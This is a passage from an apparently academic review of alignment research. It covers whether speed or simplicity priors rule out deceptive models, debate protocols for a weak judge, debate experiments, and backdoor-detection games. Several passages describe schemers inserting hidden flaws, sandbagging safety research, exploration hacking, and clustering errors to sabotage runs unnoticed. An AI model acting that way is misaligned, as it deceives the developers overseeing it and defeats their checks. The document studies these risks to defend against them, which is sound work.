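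Hubinger's result therefore shows that minimal size doesn't always rule out deception, provided that a suitable set of tasks exists. He doesn't identify such a set, and he notes that the example doesn't straightforwardly apply to real machine learning. The remaining difficulty, which he calls "forwarding the guarantee", is making a model selected for efficiency apply the same standard to any models it finds.

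A later comment on Christiano's post describes the counterexample as reasonably convincing and suggests a way around it. Suppose a model makes a forecast by searching for a second model and running it. If the people who judge the forecast understand why a safe search is better, they will trust its forecasts more. Training would then reward the first model for searching safely. The comment calls it "totally unclear" whether a speed preference could work recursively in this way.

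### Short descriptions and extra steps

A preference for simple models may favour deceptive ones. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger imagines a model made of three parts: knowledge of the world, a procedure for planning, and a goal. He assumes that the training tasks are so varied that every successful model must understand exactly what its developers want. The first two parts are then about equally long in all successful models, and only the length of the goal differs. An aligned model has to contain either a full description of the intended goal or an accurate pointer to it. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and can work out what the developers want each time it runs, so its description stays short however complicated the intended goal is.

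The deceptive model has to do this extra reasoning whenever it acts. Yonadav Shavit (2022), in *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, compares an honest program with two deceptive ones. The honest program stores a close approximation of the intended goal and pursues it. A fast deceptive program stores both the intended goal and a hidden one, and checks which to pursue. It might check whether its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, so developers couldn't produce this signal in training. A simple deceptive program stores only the hidden goal. In each episode it has to realise that it should act as its developers want, and then work out what that is.

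The table gives invented costs for each program, leaving out the planning procedure and general knowledge that all three share.

| Program | Additional description, in bits | Additional steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5,000 | 0 |
| Fast deceptive | 5,250 | 10,000 |
| Simple deceptive | 550 | 100 million |

The fast deceptive program is both longer and slower than the honest one, so no mixture of the two preferences favours it. The simple deceptive program is 4,450 bits shorter than the honest one but takes 100 million more steps, so training favours it only if one bit of description counts for more than about 22,500 steps. Shavit thinks that storing a fact usually takes fewer resources than deriving it again, because a search goes through many wrong candidates, but he calls this a vague intuition.

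The result depends heavily on how training penalizes running time. If the shared planning takes a billion steps, the simple deceptive program runs for 10% longer. Under Levin's formula, which counts running time only by its logarithm, that adds about 0.14 bits to the program's score, and it still beats the honest program by almost 4,450 bits. Shavit's argument works only if training penalizes running time itself or strictly limits it.

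Shavit proposes a strict limit on how much computation a model can do per action. Developers would start with a very low limit, train the model, and raise the limit slightly only if the model can't do the task. Once the limit is just high enough for the honest program, training can find it, while the simple deceptive program still lacks the time to reason about its situation. This works only if that extra reasoning takes a noticeable amount of time. One commenter argued that a very capable planner would need almost no extra time to infer what its developers wanted. Shavit answered that the extra time might be small but would never be negative. If it is close to zero, however, a limit that rises in steps may not separate the two programs.

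Even if a preference for fast or small models excluded deceptive ones, other kinds of misalignment would remain. Shavit's "honest" program pursues a substitute for the intended goal that works in training but may fail elsewhere. A commenter gave an example, much like the SmartVault, of an AI that learns to fool the cameras people use to judge it. Shavit agreed that his argument doesn't apply, since this AI isn't secretly pursuing something else.

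In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on deceptive alignment, Joe Carlsmith adds that some schemers have much more to compute than others. A schemer that undermines its developers before it escapes their control might insert hidden flaws into code or deliberately do poor safety research. It would have to carry out the sabotage, check that nobody would catch it, and keep its excuses consistent under scrutiny. A schemer that only waits avoids most of this work. Carlsmith describes a contest between simplicity, which favours schemers, and speed, which counts against them. Overall, he estimates a roughly 25% probability that ordinary training would produce schemers, if the AIs are sophisticated enough to scheme and have goals of their own.

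### The cost of a strong speed preference

Hubinger saw some hope in preferring fast models but doubted that developers could select strongly for speed without making models worse on new data. His evidence was double descent, in which a growing network's errors on new data fall, rise to a peak at about the size where the network can just fit all its training data, and then fall again. In the translation experiment he cited, the smallest network that fitted the training data was about the worst on new data. He concluded that patterns in real data have short descriptions but are not necessarily fast to compute.

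This counts against choosing the smallest network that fits perfectly. It applies less to a mild preference for speed, and a network's size is only a rough measure of the computation its learned algorithm needs. Shavit thinks some preference for speed would do little harm to performance. Such a preference would also let developers train on more examples with the same budget.

The Alignment Research Center requires a safe method to cost about as much as ordinary training, so it matters how much a speed limit reduces performance. If only a severe limit excluded deception, someone else would probably train a larger model without one.

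### Counting models that training never picks

Hubinger also makes the simplicity argument by counting models. Only a few models have the intended goal, but a deceptive model could have almost any long-term goal, so there are many more deceptive models. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that the same reasoning would lead to a false prediction about ordinary neural networks.

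Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training examples has more than 430 million digits. Only a tiny fraction of these functions get even half of the other problems right. Judging by the count alone, we would expect training to almost always produce a network that fails on new problems, yet this network learned to generalise. Networks can represent the bad functions, so an inability to do so doesn't explain the result. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail on new data. These networks scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%, while ordinary training reached 98.5%.

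Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely when there is no reason to prefer any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* uses the classic example of a random chord drawn across a circle. The probability that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/4, 1/3 or 1/2, depending on the procedure for drawing it. Likewise, we can't infer much from a count of goals without knowing how training selects among them.

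The comparison with failed generalisation is weaker as direct evidence against scheming. A network that has only memorised its training data fails on new examples of the same kind, while a schemer, by definition, does well on them. Good test scores show that training doesn't pick functions at random, but not which of two high-scoring models it is more likely to produce. Carlsmith replied along similar lines that generalisation counts against scheming only if the biases responsible for it also disfavour schemers. In *Scheming AIs*, he had endorsed a looser version of the counting argument rather than a strict count, in which the many ways a model could end up scheming make the possibility worth taking seriously.

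Belrose and Pope briefly propose two such biases. Deep networks behave partly like collections of shallower ones, which would make it hard to implement long chains of reasoning about when to deceive. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually as the input changes, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it detects that it can escape. The second argument is weaker if the sign that it can escape is conspicuous.

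They also deny that "simple" has a clear meaning here. If it means having a short description in a language that gives likely hypotheses short descriptions, then calling schemers simple only restates that they are likely. Their most damaging objection is to the idea of a planner with an interchangeable goal, which both Hubinger's three-part model and Shavit's programs rely on. Keeping a planner general enough to serve any goal is inefficient, and a network trained for particular tasks does better with specialised habits. One of Shavit's commenters made much the same objection. Without a separate goal, a schemer can't get a shorter description by having a simpler goal, and there are no possible goals to count.

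### What real training charges for

Neither prior describes ordinary training exactly. In a standard neural network, every pass through the layers takes the same amount of computation, however the network uses it. Hubinger notes that this acts as a hard cap on running time. A model that uses part of a pass to reason about its situation is at a disadvantage only if it needed that capacity for the task. In a large network with spare capacity, the disadvantage could be close to zero.

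The evidence for a simplicity bias is better but indirect. Christiano points to weight sharing, which shortens a network's description by using the same numbers in many places. Hubinger cites networks that do badly on arithmetic for a long time and then settle on the exact algorithm. He also cites Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent reached particular solutions about as often as randomly choosing weights did, counting only choices that fitted the data. These results suggest a stable preference for some functions over others, but they don't show that a schemer's goal would have a short description in the relevant sense.

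Different training runs can also produce different models. When researchers trained copies of the language model BERT further on the same data, the copies sometimes generalised quite differently, and reinforcement learning often succeeds on some runs and fails on others. Hubinger leaned slightly toward the view that the path training takes doesn't much affect the resulting model, but thought either view could be right.

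If the route training takes matters, a model may acquire a slightly wrong goal before it understands its own training. A small change that makes this goal long-term would then give the model a reason to do what training rewards, while correcting the goal might take many more steps. Shavit leaves out this possibility because his argument compares only the scores of finished programs.

In 2022, Hubinger suggested that letting a model reason in words might create some pressure for speed, because the model would take the shortest chain of steps that solved each problem. He expected this to prevent deception on easy inputs but not on those that need complex reasoning anyway. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train many models to reason at length before they answer. If the reward depends only on the final answer, it does not penalise extra steps, so training will favour longer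 reasoning wherever that improves accuracy.

Developers can penalize long reasoning, but the penalty may be too small to matter. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and every 5,000 words of reasoning lowers the reward by 0.1. Using 50 words to decide whether to behave well would then lower it by 0.001. A model could make up for that by answering correctly just over 0.1 percentage points more often.

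Memory weakens the pressure further. Shavit warns that his argument may fail for a model that carries information from one episode to the next outside its weights, because the model can compute a strategy once and reuse it. The simple deceptive program in the example above needs 100 million extra steps per episode, but if it could spread those steps over a million episodes, the average would fall to 100 per episode. Shavit recommends avoiding such memory, but this would rule out many useful assistants that keep notes on long projects.

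### A guarantee about likely models

A prior can at best support a claim about which models training is likely to produce. Suppose there is one aligned model and about a million (2²⁰) deceptive ones, each with a different hidden goal, and the prior penalizes each deceptive model by 30 bits more than the aligned one. Each deceptive model then has 2⁻³⁰ times the weight of the aligned model, so together they have 2⁻¹⁰ times its weight. A training process that samples according to these weights will produce a deceptive model about once in a thousand runs. A process that always finds the model with the smallest penalty will never produce a deceptive one, however small the difference in penalty.

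Hubinger guesses that training currently favours deceptive models over aligned ones, and describes developers as some number of bits "underwater". At 10 bits, about one training run in a thousand would produce an aligned model, and he thinks a modest change to training might be enough. At 10,000 bits, developers might have to redesign training completely. He doesn't know which figure is closer. Repeating the training many times would help only if developers could recognise the aligned model, since aligned and deceptive models behave the same way in training.

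A low probability of deception also differs from a low error rate. A developer who trains one model and uses it for a million jobs has drawn from the prior only once. If that model is deceptive, it has the same hidden goal in all million jobs, and its failures may happen at the same time.

The existence of a deceptive model somewhere in the space doesn't by itself defeat the approach, because gradient descent isn't searching for one, as Shlegeris's distinction implies. But a speed preference works only against models that must do extra computation to deceive. A model that fails erratically, or that pursues the wrong thing out of habit as in Wei Dai's example, does no such computation, and a tighter compute limit might even make it err more often.

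## Debate: guarantees for a weak judge with stronger AI debaters

A preference for fast or short models can make deception less likely, but developers can't use it to check whether a particular answer is true. Debate, one of the methods that ARC took for granted in the third round of its SmartVault game, is meant to help with that. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a person who knows much less than either of them, and training rewards the system that convinces the person. The idea comes from interactive proofs, a branch of complexity theory in which a weak party checks the claims of a much stronger one.

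### Checking a stronger party

An interactive proof is a conversation between a prover, who claims that something is true and may have unlimited computing power, and a verifier, who has little. The verifier asks questions that the prover can't predict. For example, suppose a colour-blind verifier holds two balls, and a prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. The prover can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if the balls are identical, and would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. So after 20 correct answers, the verifier can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference.

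In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE by exchanging messages with a prover that has unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input. The algorithm may take exponentially many steps as long as it reuses its memory. PSPACE contains all of NP, along with problems such as deciding who wins a board game of limited length if both sides play perfectly.

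Shamir's theorem requires an exact mathematical definition of the problem, so developers can't apply it directly to AI oversight. They have no formula for what people would approve of and can only ask people. Complexity theorists call such a source of answers an oracle. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem doesn't hold in general for computations that consult an oracle. A weak verifier can still check these computations if two provers compete.

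### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed such a competition as a way to train AI systems. Two agents each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, after which a person decides which of them said the most useful true things. One agent's gain is the other's loss, and both learn by playing against each other, as Go programs do. After training, developers can use the answers without running the debates.

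In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday, with Alice arguing for Alaska and Bob for Bali. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that express passport service takes only two weeks. The traveller might not have thought of any of this, but can judge Bob's last statement. The debate follows only one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and a debater who switches answers loses. The proposal depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments.

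To prove their theorem, Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm H. If H answers questions alone, it can solve the problems in P. If Alice may supply evidence x for H to check, it can solve those in NP. If Bob may then reply with y, Alice wins when there is an x such that H accepts for every y. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition. They prove that with polynomially many statements, a suitable judge can decide any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally.

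One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are only 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). A judge who can add, and can test one number for primality, will catch her as follows:

1. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. She correctly gives 4 for 1–8, so she has to give 3 for 9–16, where there are 2.
2. Bob chooses 9–16. Alice gives 1 for 9–12 and 2 for 13–16, where there is 1.
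3. Bob chooses 13–16. Alice gives 1 for 13–14 and 1 for 15–16, where there are none.
4. Bob chooses 15–16. Alice says that 15 is prime and 16 is not.
5. Bob chooses 15. The judge finds that it is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false half to choose. The debate needs four halvings for 16 numbers and only 1,000 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the judge's work stays small even when the range is enormous.

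### A flaw that neither debater can find

Bob could win only because he knew how many primes were in each range. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, which no computer will ever complete. The theorem assumes that the debaters can do this. Irving and colleagues present the complexity classes only as analogies and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. But the theorem leaves open whether an honest debater would still win when both debaters have limited computation.

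In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a reason to doubt it. They tested debate with people as judges and debaters, largely on physics questions, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even though both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and its conclusion follows only if all of them are true. Exactly one step is false, but neither debater knows which, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a 1% chance of being false. If the judge examines a single step, it will be true 99 times in 100, and in those cases the dishonest debater will win.

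The judge can't solve this by distrusting every long argument, because a correct one may look the same as a flawed one. A dishonest critic can claim that each step of a sound 100-step argument has a 1% chance of being false. Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one false step. If the judge checks one random step and finds it true, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 50.25%. If the judge checks 50 steps and finds them all true, it rises to about 67%. The judge could check all 100 steps, but not every step of a billion-step argument.

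A dishonest debater can easily produce such an argument. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, the large number from the previous section that nobody has factored. A standard test shows that it isn't prime, but a dishonest debater can still claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always identify the false one could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that testing for primality is much easier than factoring. They found no similar warning sign in the physics arguments.

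An argument is easier to check if its conclusion holds despite a few mistakes. If an argument has 100 steps and its conclusion is wrong only when at least 20 of them are false, then checking 10 random steps will expose a false one about 90% of the time when the conclusion is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions in the class MA, which are those with a polynomial-length proof that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can check. People often know more than they can prove this way. For example, long experience may give an expert good reason to be 90% sure of an answer, even if the expert can't write out an argument that a layperson could follow.

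### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that limitation and show what debate can still achieve. In their doubly-efficient debate, the honest side needs only polynomial work and must win on every question with a probability above one half by a fixed margin, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computation. The judge should need very few human judgements, however long the argument is.

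When people always judge the same thing the same way, the protocol is simple:

1. Alice writes out every step of the computation that leads to her answer.
2. Bob names one step as wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person if it requires human judgement.

If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong. Bob can find it by going through the list, because each step is simple enough for him to predict what a person would say. In the 100-step argument he might name step 63, and the judge would check only that step. An opponent with exponentially more computation gains no advantage, because no correct transcript leads to a wrong answer. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to T log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant.

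This protocol uses cross-examination, an addition by Barnes and Christiano that lets the judge question separate copies of a debater. The copies can't coordinate, so a debater that lies has to commit to the details in advance or risk its copies contradicting each other. The judge can also look up single steps without reading the rest of the transcript.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version for questions that people don't always answer the same way. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would say "yes". The debaters then pick "yes" with that probability, using a random number that they generate jointly so that neither can control it. Bob can stop the process at any step. People then judge that step many times, and Alice loses if the proportion of "yes" answers is too far from the probability she stated. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, for example,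 she might say that there is a 75% chance that a person would find a serious flaw in a particular study. If Bob stopped there, human raters would test that estimate.

The honest side wins this version with probability at least 3/5. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority result raises this to about 98%. The theorem assumes that the final answer isn't too sensitive to individual judgements. If the probability of every human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than Kδ, for some number K. The number of human judgements grows as K², so the method saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T.

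A 100-step argument that needs every step to be right fails this condition. The argument always passes if people are certain to approve each step, but it passes only 37% of the time if they approve each step with probability 99%. A change of one percentage point per step therefore lowers the pass rate by 63 points, so K is at least 63 and K² is at least nearly 4,000. Checking the whole argument once takes only 100 judgements.

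The constant factors are also large. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of a disputed step. A version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues verified by computer has different constants, and researchers rarely try to keep them small in proofs of this kind. The theorem describes how the required work grows with the length of the argument, but nobody could run the protocol with these numbers.

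The other condition is that a complete argument must exist in steps that people can judge, and be short enough for an AI to write. An AI that proposed a change to a large program would have to document how and why every part works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impossible, because an AI may reach its answer by a short route of its own while the version that people can judge is far too long to write. The debaters can then explore only part of the argument, as in the prime-counting example, and a dishonest debater can again hide a flaw.

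### Letting the critic be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, bring back partial exploration but no longer require the critic to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is. Their protocol works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes". Alice receives a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
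2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, about right or too low, and offers q subclaims to support her view.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over which subclaims are true.
4. The protocol draws a set of answers from this distribution and works out what they imply for the current claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other.
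5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats with larger rewards.
6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the draw from Bob's distribution.

In the 100-step argument with one false step, Bob says that the conclusion is certainly false and that exactly one step is wrong, with each step equally likely to be the wrong one. He therefore gives each step a 99% probability of being true, which is consistent with his view of the conclusion. Alice has to pick a step and bet that 99% is too low or too high. If she bets that it is too low, she gains 0.01 when the step is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. Since she doesn't know where the flaw is, she averages zero, and Bob defeats the argument without finding the error.

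By the general theorem, for any fixed strategy of Alice's, some Bob limits her average payoff to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the probability that her answers are correct, d is the depth of the argument, ρ measures its sensitivity, and η is an error that Bob can shrink by doing more work. The theorem also guarantees an honest Alice at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on most questions, against a Bob of any size. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice gets at least 1/256 on those questions, while an Alice who is right 90% of the time gets at most 0.9/256 + η on average.

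Bob's effort is "comparable" to Alice's only in a limited sense. It grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten and about 10⁹⁰ for a hundred, so in practice Alice would have to arrange a 100-step argument in several levels instead of presenting every step at once. The proof also shows only that a suitable strategy for Bob exists. It constructs that strategy with a procedure that requires the true answers, so developers can't run it and would have to hope that training finds something similar.

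The second part of the theorem requires that Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and that her argument is stable. If Bob's probability of error on each subclaim is at most ε, the claim that the subclaims support is wrong with probability at most ρε. The main theorem in the 2025 version of the paper had an error because that version defined stability differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the error in July 2026.

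Arguments from accumulated evidence can be stable. Suppose two-thirds of studies find a drug effective, and the claim is that most do. Bob has to reject a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn it. If he doubts each of them with probability 1%, the claim fails with probability at most 4%, so ρ is 4.

A proof that needs all 100 steps is unstable. Suppose the proof is correct, but Bob insists that exactly one step is wrong and gives each step a 1% chance of being the wrong one. His error on each step is only 1%, but he is completely wrong about the conclusion, so ρ is 100. If developers ran a single level of this debate with the rewards set for ρ = 4, an honest Alice would earn 0.01 instead of the 0.0625 she would have earned for a stable argument. In the drug debate, by contrast, Bob could deny the conclusion only by being at least 25% wrong about some study, and Alice could choose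 that study and earn more than 0.0625.

Some true claims will fail, since Alice may have no stable argument for them. This makes the protocol less useful, but instability doesn't let false arguments win, because the limit on a dishonest Alice's payoff holds whether or not her argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might give computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on evidence.

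| Protocol | Honest side's computation | Dishonest opponent | Main conditions | Where honesty wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 debate | unlimited | unlimited | optimal play | every question |
| Doubly-efficient debate | polynomial | unlimited | full argument written out, small K | every question, with probability at least 3/5 |
| Prover-estimator, honest prover | enough to answer every subclaim | unlimited | stable argument | most questions from a distribution |
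| Prover-estimator, honest estimator | somewhat more than the prover's | bounded prover | few subclaims per round | on average over a distribution |

### What training has to add

These theorems describe what good players can do, but they don't establish that training will produce good players. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute work out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl and her colleagues imagine an AI that does research for the company that built it. The AI works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and returns something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the AI sabotages the research, for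 example by faking data.

Their argument needs four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with any other strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the AI gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued debate and retraining keep that fraction below some limit ε during use.
4. The AI can't cause unacceptable harm with an error rate of ε.

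The debate theorems mainly support the second claim. For the first, Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces it. A debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning of it. Training could then converge without reaching the equilibrium the theorem describes. One possible test is to hold Alice fixed and keep training Bob. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee.

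The prover-estimator theorem assumes that Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds as well as he can. To reach this kind of equilibrium, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she learns from debating a well-prepared opponent.

The second claim also depends on the human judges. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out over many debates, but if judges are consistently biased in the same way, training will teach the AI to exploit that bias. A debater might also use one word in different senses in different subclaims, so that each looks right on its own. Cross-examination, which prover-estimator debate doesn't include, can expose this trick. Some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which projects are promising, may have no step-by-step justification for the debaters to give.

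Even if training succeeds, the guarantee is only for the average case. If Alice can answer and stably support nearly all the questions drawn from a distribution μ, then by the theorem she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of them correctly at the right equilibrium. With ε = 0.1%, up to 5,000 answers in a million could still be wrong, and they might be the most important ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge won't always identify the right side and that the payoff is only correlated with correctness. The bound also doesn't apply to questions from other distributions, so the third claim requires training to continue during use.

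Buhl and colleagues restrict their argument to low-stakes settings for this reason. For the fourth claim, they assume that every remaining error is as harmful as a skilled adversary could make it. They then argue that effective sabotage takes some minimum number of bad actions, Z, within one run.

How much protection this gives depends on how errors cluster. Suppose each run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and sabotage takes 10 bad actions. A run then contains one error on average. If errors are independent, only about one run in ten million will contain 10 or more. But over 1,000 runs the AI makes about 1,000 errors, and a strategic AI could concentrate them, making ten in each of 100 runs. It would then sabotage 10% of the runs with the same average error rate. Resetting the data centre makes coordination harder, though Buhl and colleagues note that copies of one system might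 coordinate without communicating.

They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to alignment safety cases more generally. Engineers in industries such as aviation use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, but alignment researchers have mostly used them to justify a system after building it.

### Experiments with weak judges

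Most experiments have tested the simpler claim that hearing an opposing side helps a weak judge. Debate has done best when the debaters could see information that the judge couldn't. In a small test from the 2018 paper, two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Results have been less consistent when the judge can see everything the debaters can.

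*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied that harder case. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The problems came from 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles, so the researchers could check every answer. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Their score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

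| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

The gains came mostly from judges who stopped accepting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to repeat its objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

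Removing the rebuttals also made no measurable difference, and a single criticism provided nearly all the benefit. In the theorems, much of debate's power comes from following an argument through many rounds, so these results support using AI critics more than they support multi-round debate.

Human judges gained something from debate in another recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Its five experiments had 507 participants and covered ten unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

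Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which wasn't a significant change. This is real progress against mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their p-value of 1.0 is no evidence of an effect. In another protocol, weighted voting among several human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

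Results with AI judges were mixed. Debate increased GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but may have reduced Claude Sonnet 4's, which fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (p = 0.068). Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. These results matter because developers can't afford a human judge for every debate in training and would probably use models to predict human verdicts.

Elasky and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen, but success rates in all four games fell as that system became stronger.

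The theory is about training models through debate, but only a few experiments have done this. According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) improved mathematical accuracy by training with a weaker AI judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Carro and colleagues credit Kenton and colleagues (2026) with the first evidence that debate training leads to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what the developers wanted. Neither result shows that training reaches the equilibria in the theorems.

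### If the liar is limited or erratic

Limiting a dishonest debater's computation helps less than it might seem to. Doubly-efficient debate already works against an opponent with unlimited computation. Obfuscated arguments succeed because the honest debater's computation is limited. Even a weak dishonest debater can use them, since it takes almost no work to claim that a number has no factors in some range.

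Prover-estimator debate does need the limit. Its guarantee compares Bob with the Alice he faces, so it can fail if Alice has much more computation than the Bob that developers can run. In the 100-step example, an Alice who could locate the flaw would avoid it by choosing a true step, and she would collect 0.01 every time instead of averaging zero.

Limiting the liar's computing power might also remove the need for a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends single-prover protocols to computations that consult an oracle. It cites earlier work, beginning with Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali, on protocols that let a verifier check any NP statement very quickly if cheating provers are limited to polynomial time. With a single prover, developers wouldn't have to worry that a critic was holding back. But protection that works only against polynomial-time cheaters usually depends on unproved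 cryptographic assumptions, as the signatures in the coding example do.

A system that lies erratically is easier to catch in some ways. If its answers change from run to run, cross-examining separate copies will expose contradictions. If its errors are independent, the chance of ten errors in one run of the imagined research project is one in ten million, as calculated above, far below the 10% that a strategic system could achieve.

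Erratic behaviour also affects the honest debater, which the theorems assume plays well. Having several copies of Bob read the transcript would help catch flaws that one copy misses by chance, but not a flaw that is too hard for any of them to find. Alice could introduce such a flaw by accident, since an honest mistake deep in a long argument can be just as hard to locate as a planned one.

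## Detecting a hidden backdoor: what is possible with unlimited and with limited computation

Even when debate training succeeds, a small fraction of the AI's answers may be wrong, and a deceptive model could fail only when it matters most. A developer might try to catch these failures by examining each input together with the model's weights before acting on the output. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano and colleagues study a simplified version of this task, the game mentioned earlier in which a defender tries to notice a backdoor's trigger.

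In the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the original function corresponds to an aligned model, the backdoored function to a deceptively aligned one, and the trigger to an input that the model takes as a sign that it is no longer in training. In reality, ordinary training would produce the deceptive model, so the analogy treats training as an adversary. Hilton (2024) calls this a worst-case assumption in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk about the paper.

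The defender judges a particular input because detecting a backdoor from the model alone can be impossible. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022, under cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors are undetectable to any efficient defender who has no particular input to examine. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents others that even unlimited computation would not reveal. But a developer who detects the trigger when it appears in an input can withhold the output without determining whether the model as a whole is sound.

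### The game, move by move

Let F be a class of functions that take n bits and return 0 or 1. A model with longer outputs fits this description if we read its output one bit at a time. The game goes as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D fixes the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
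4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger.
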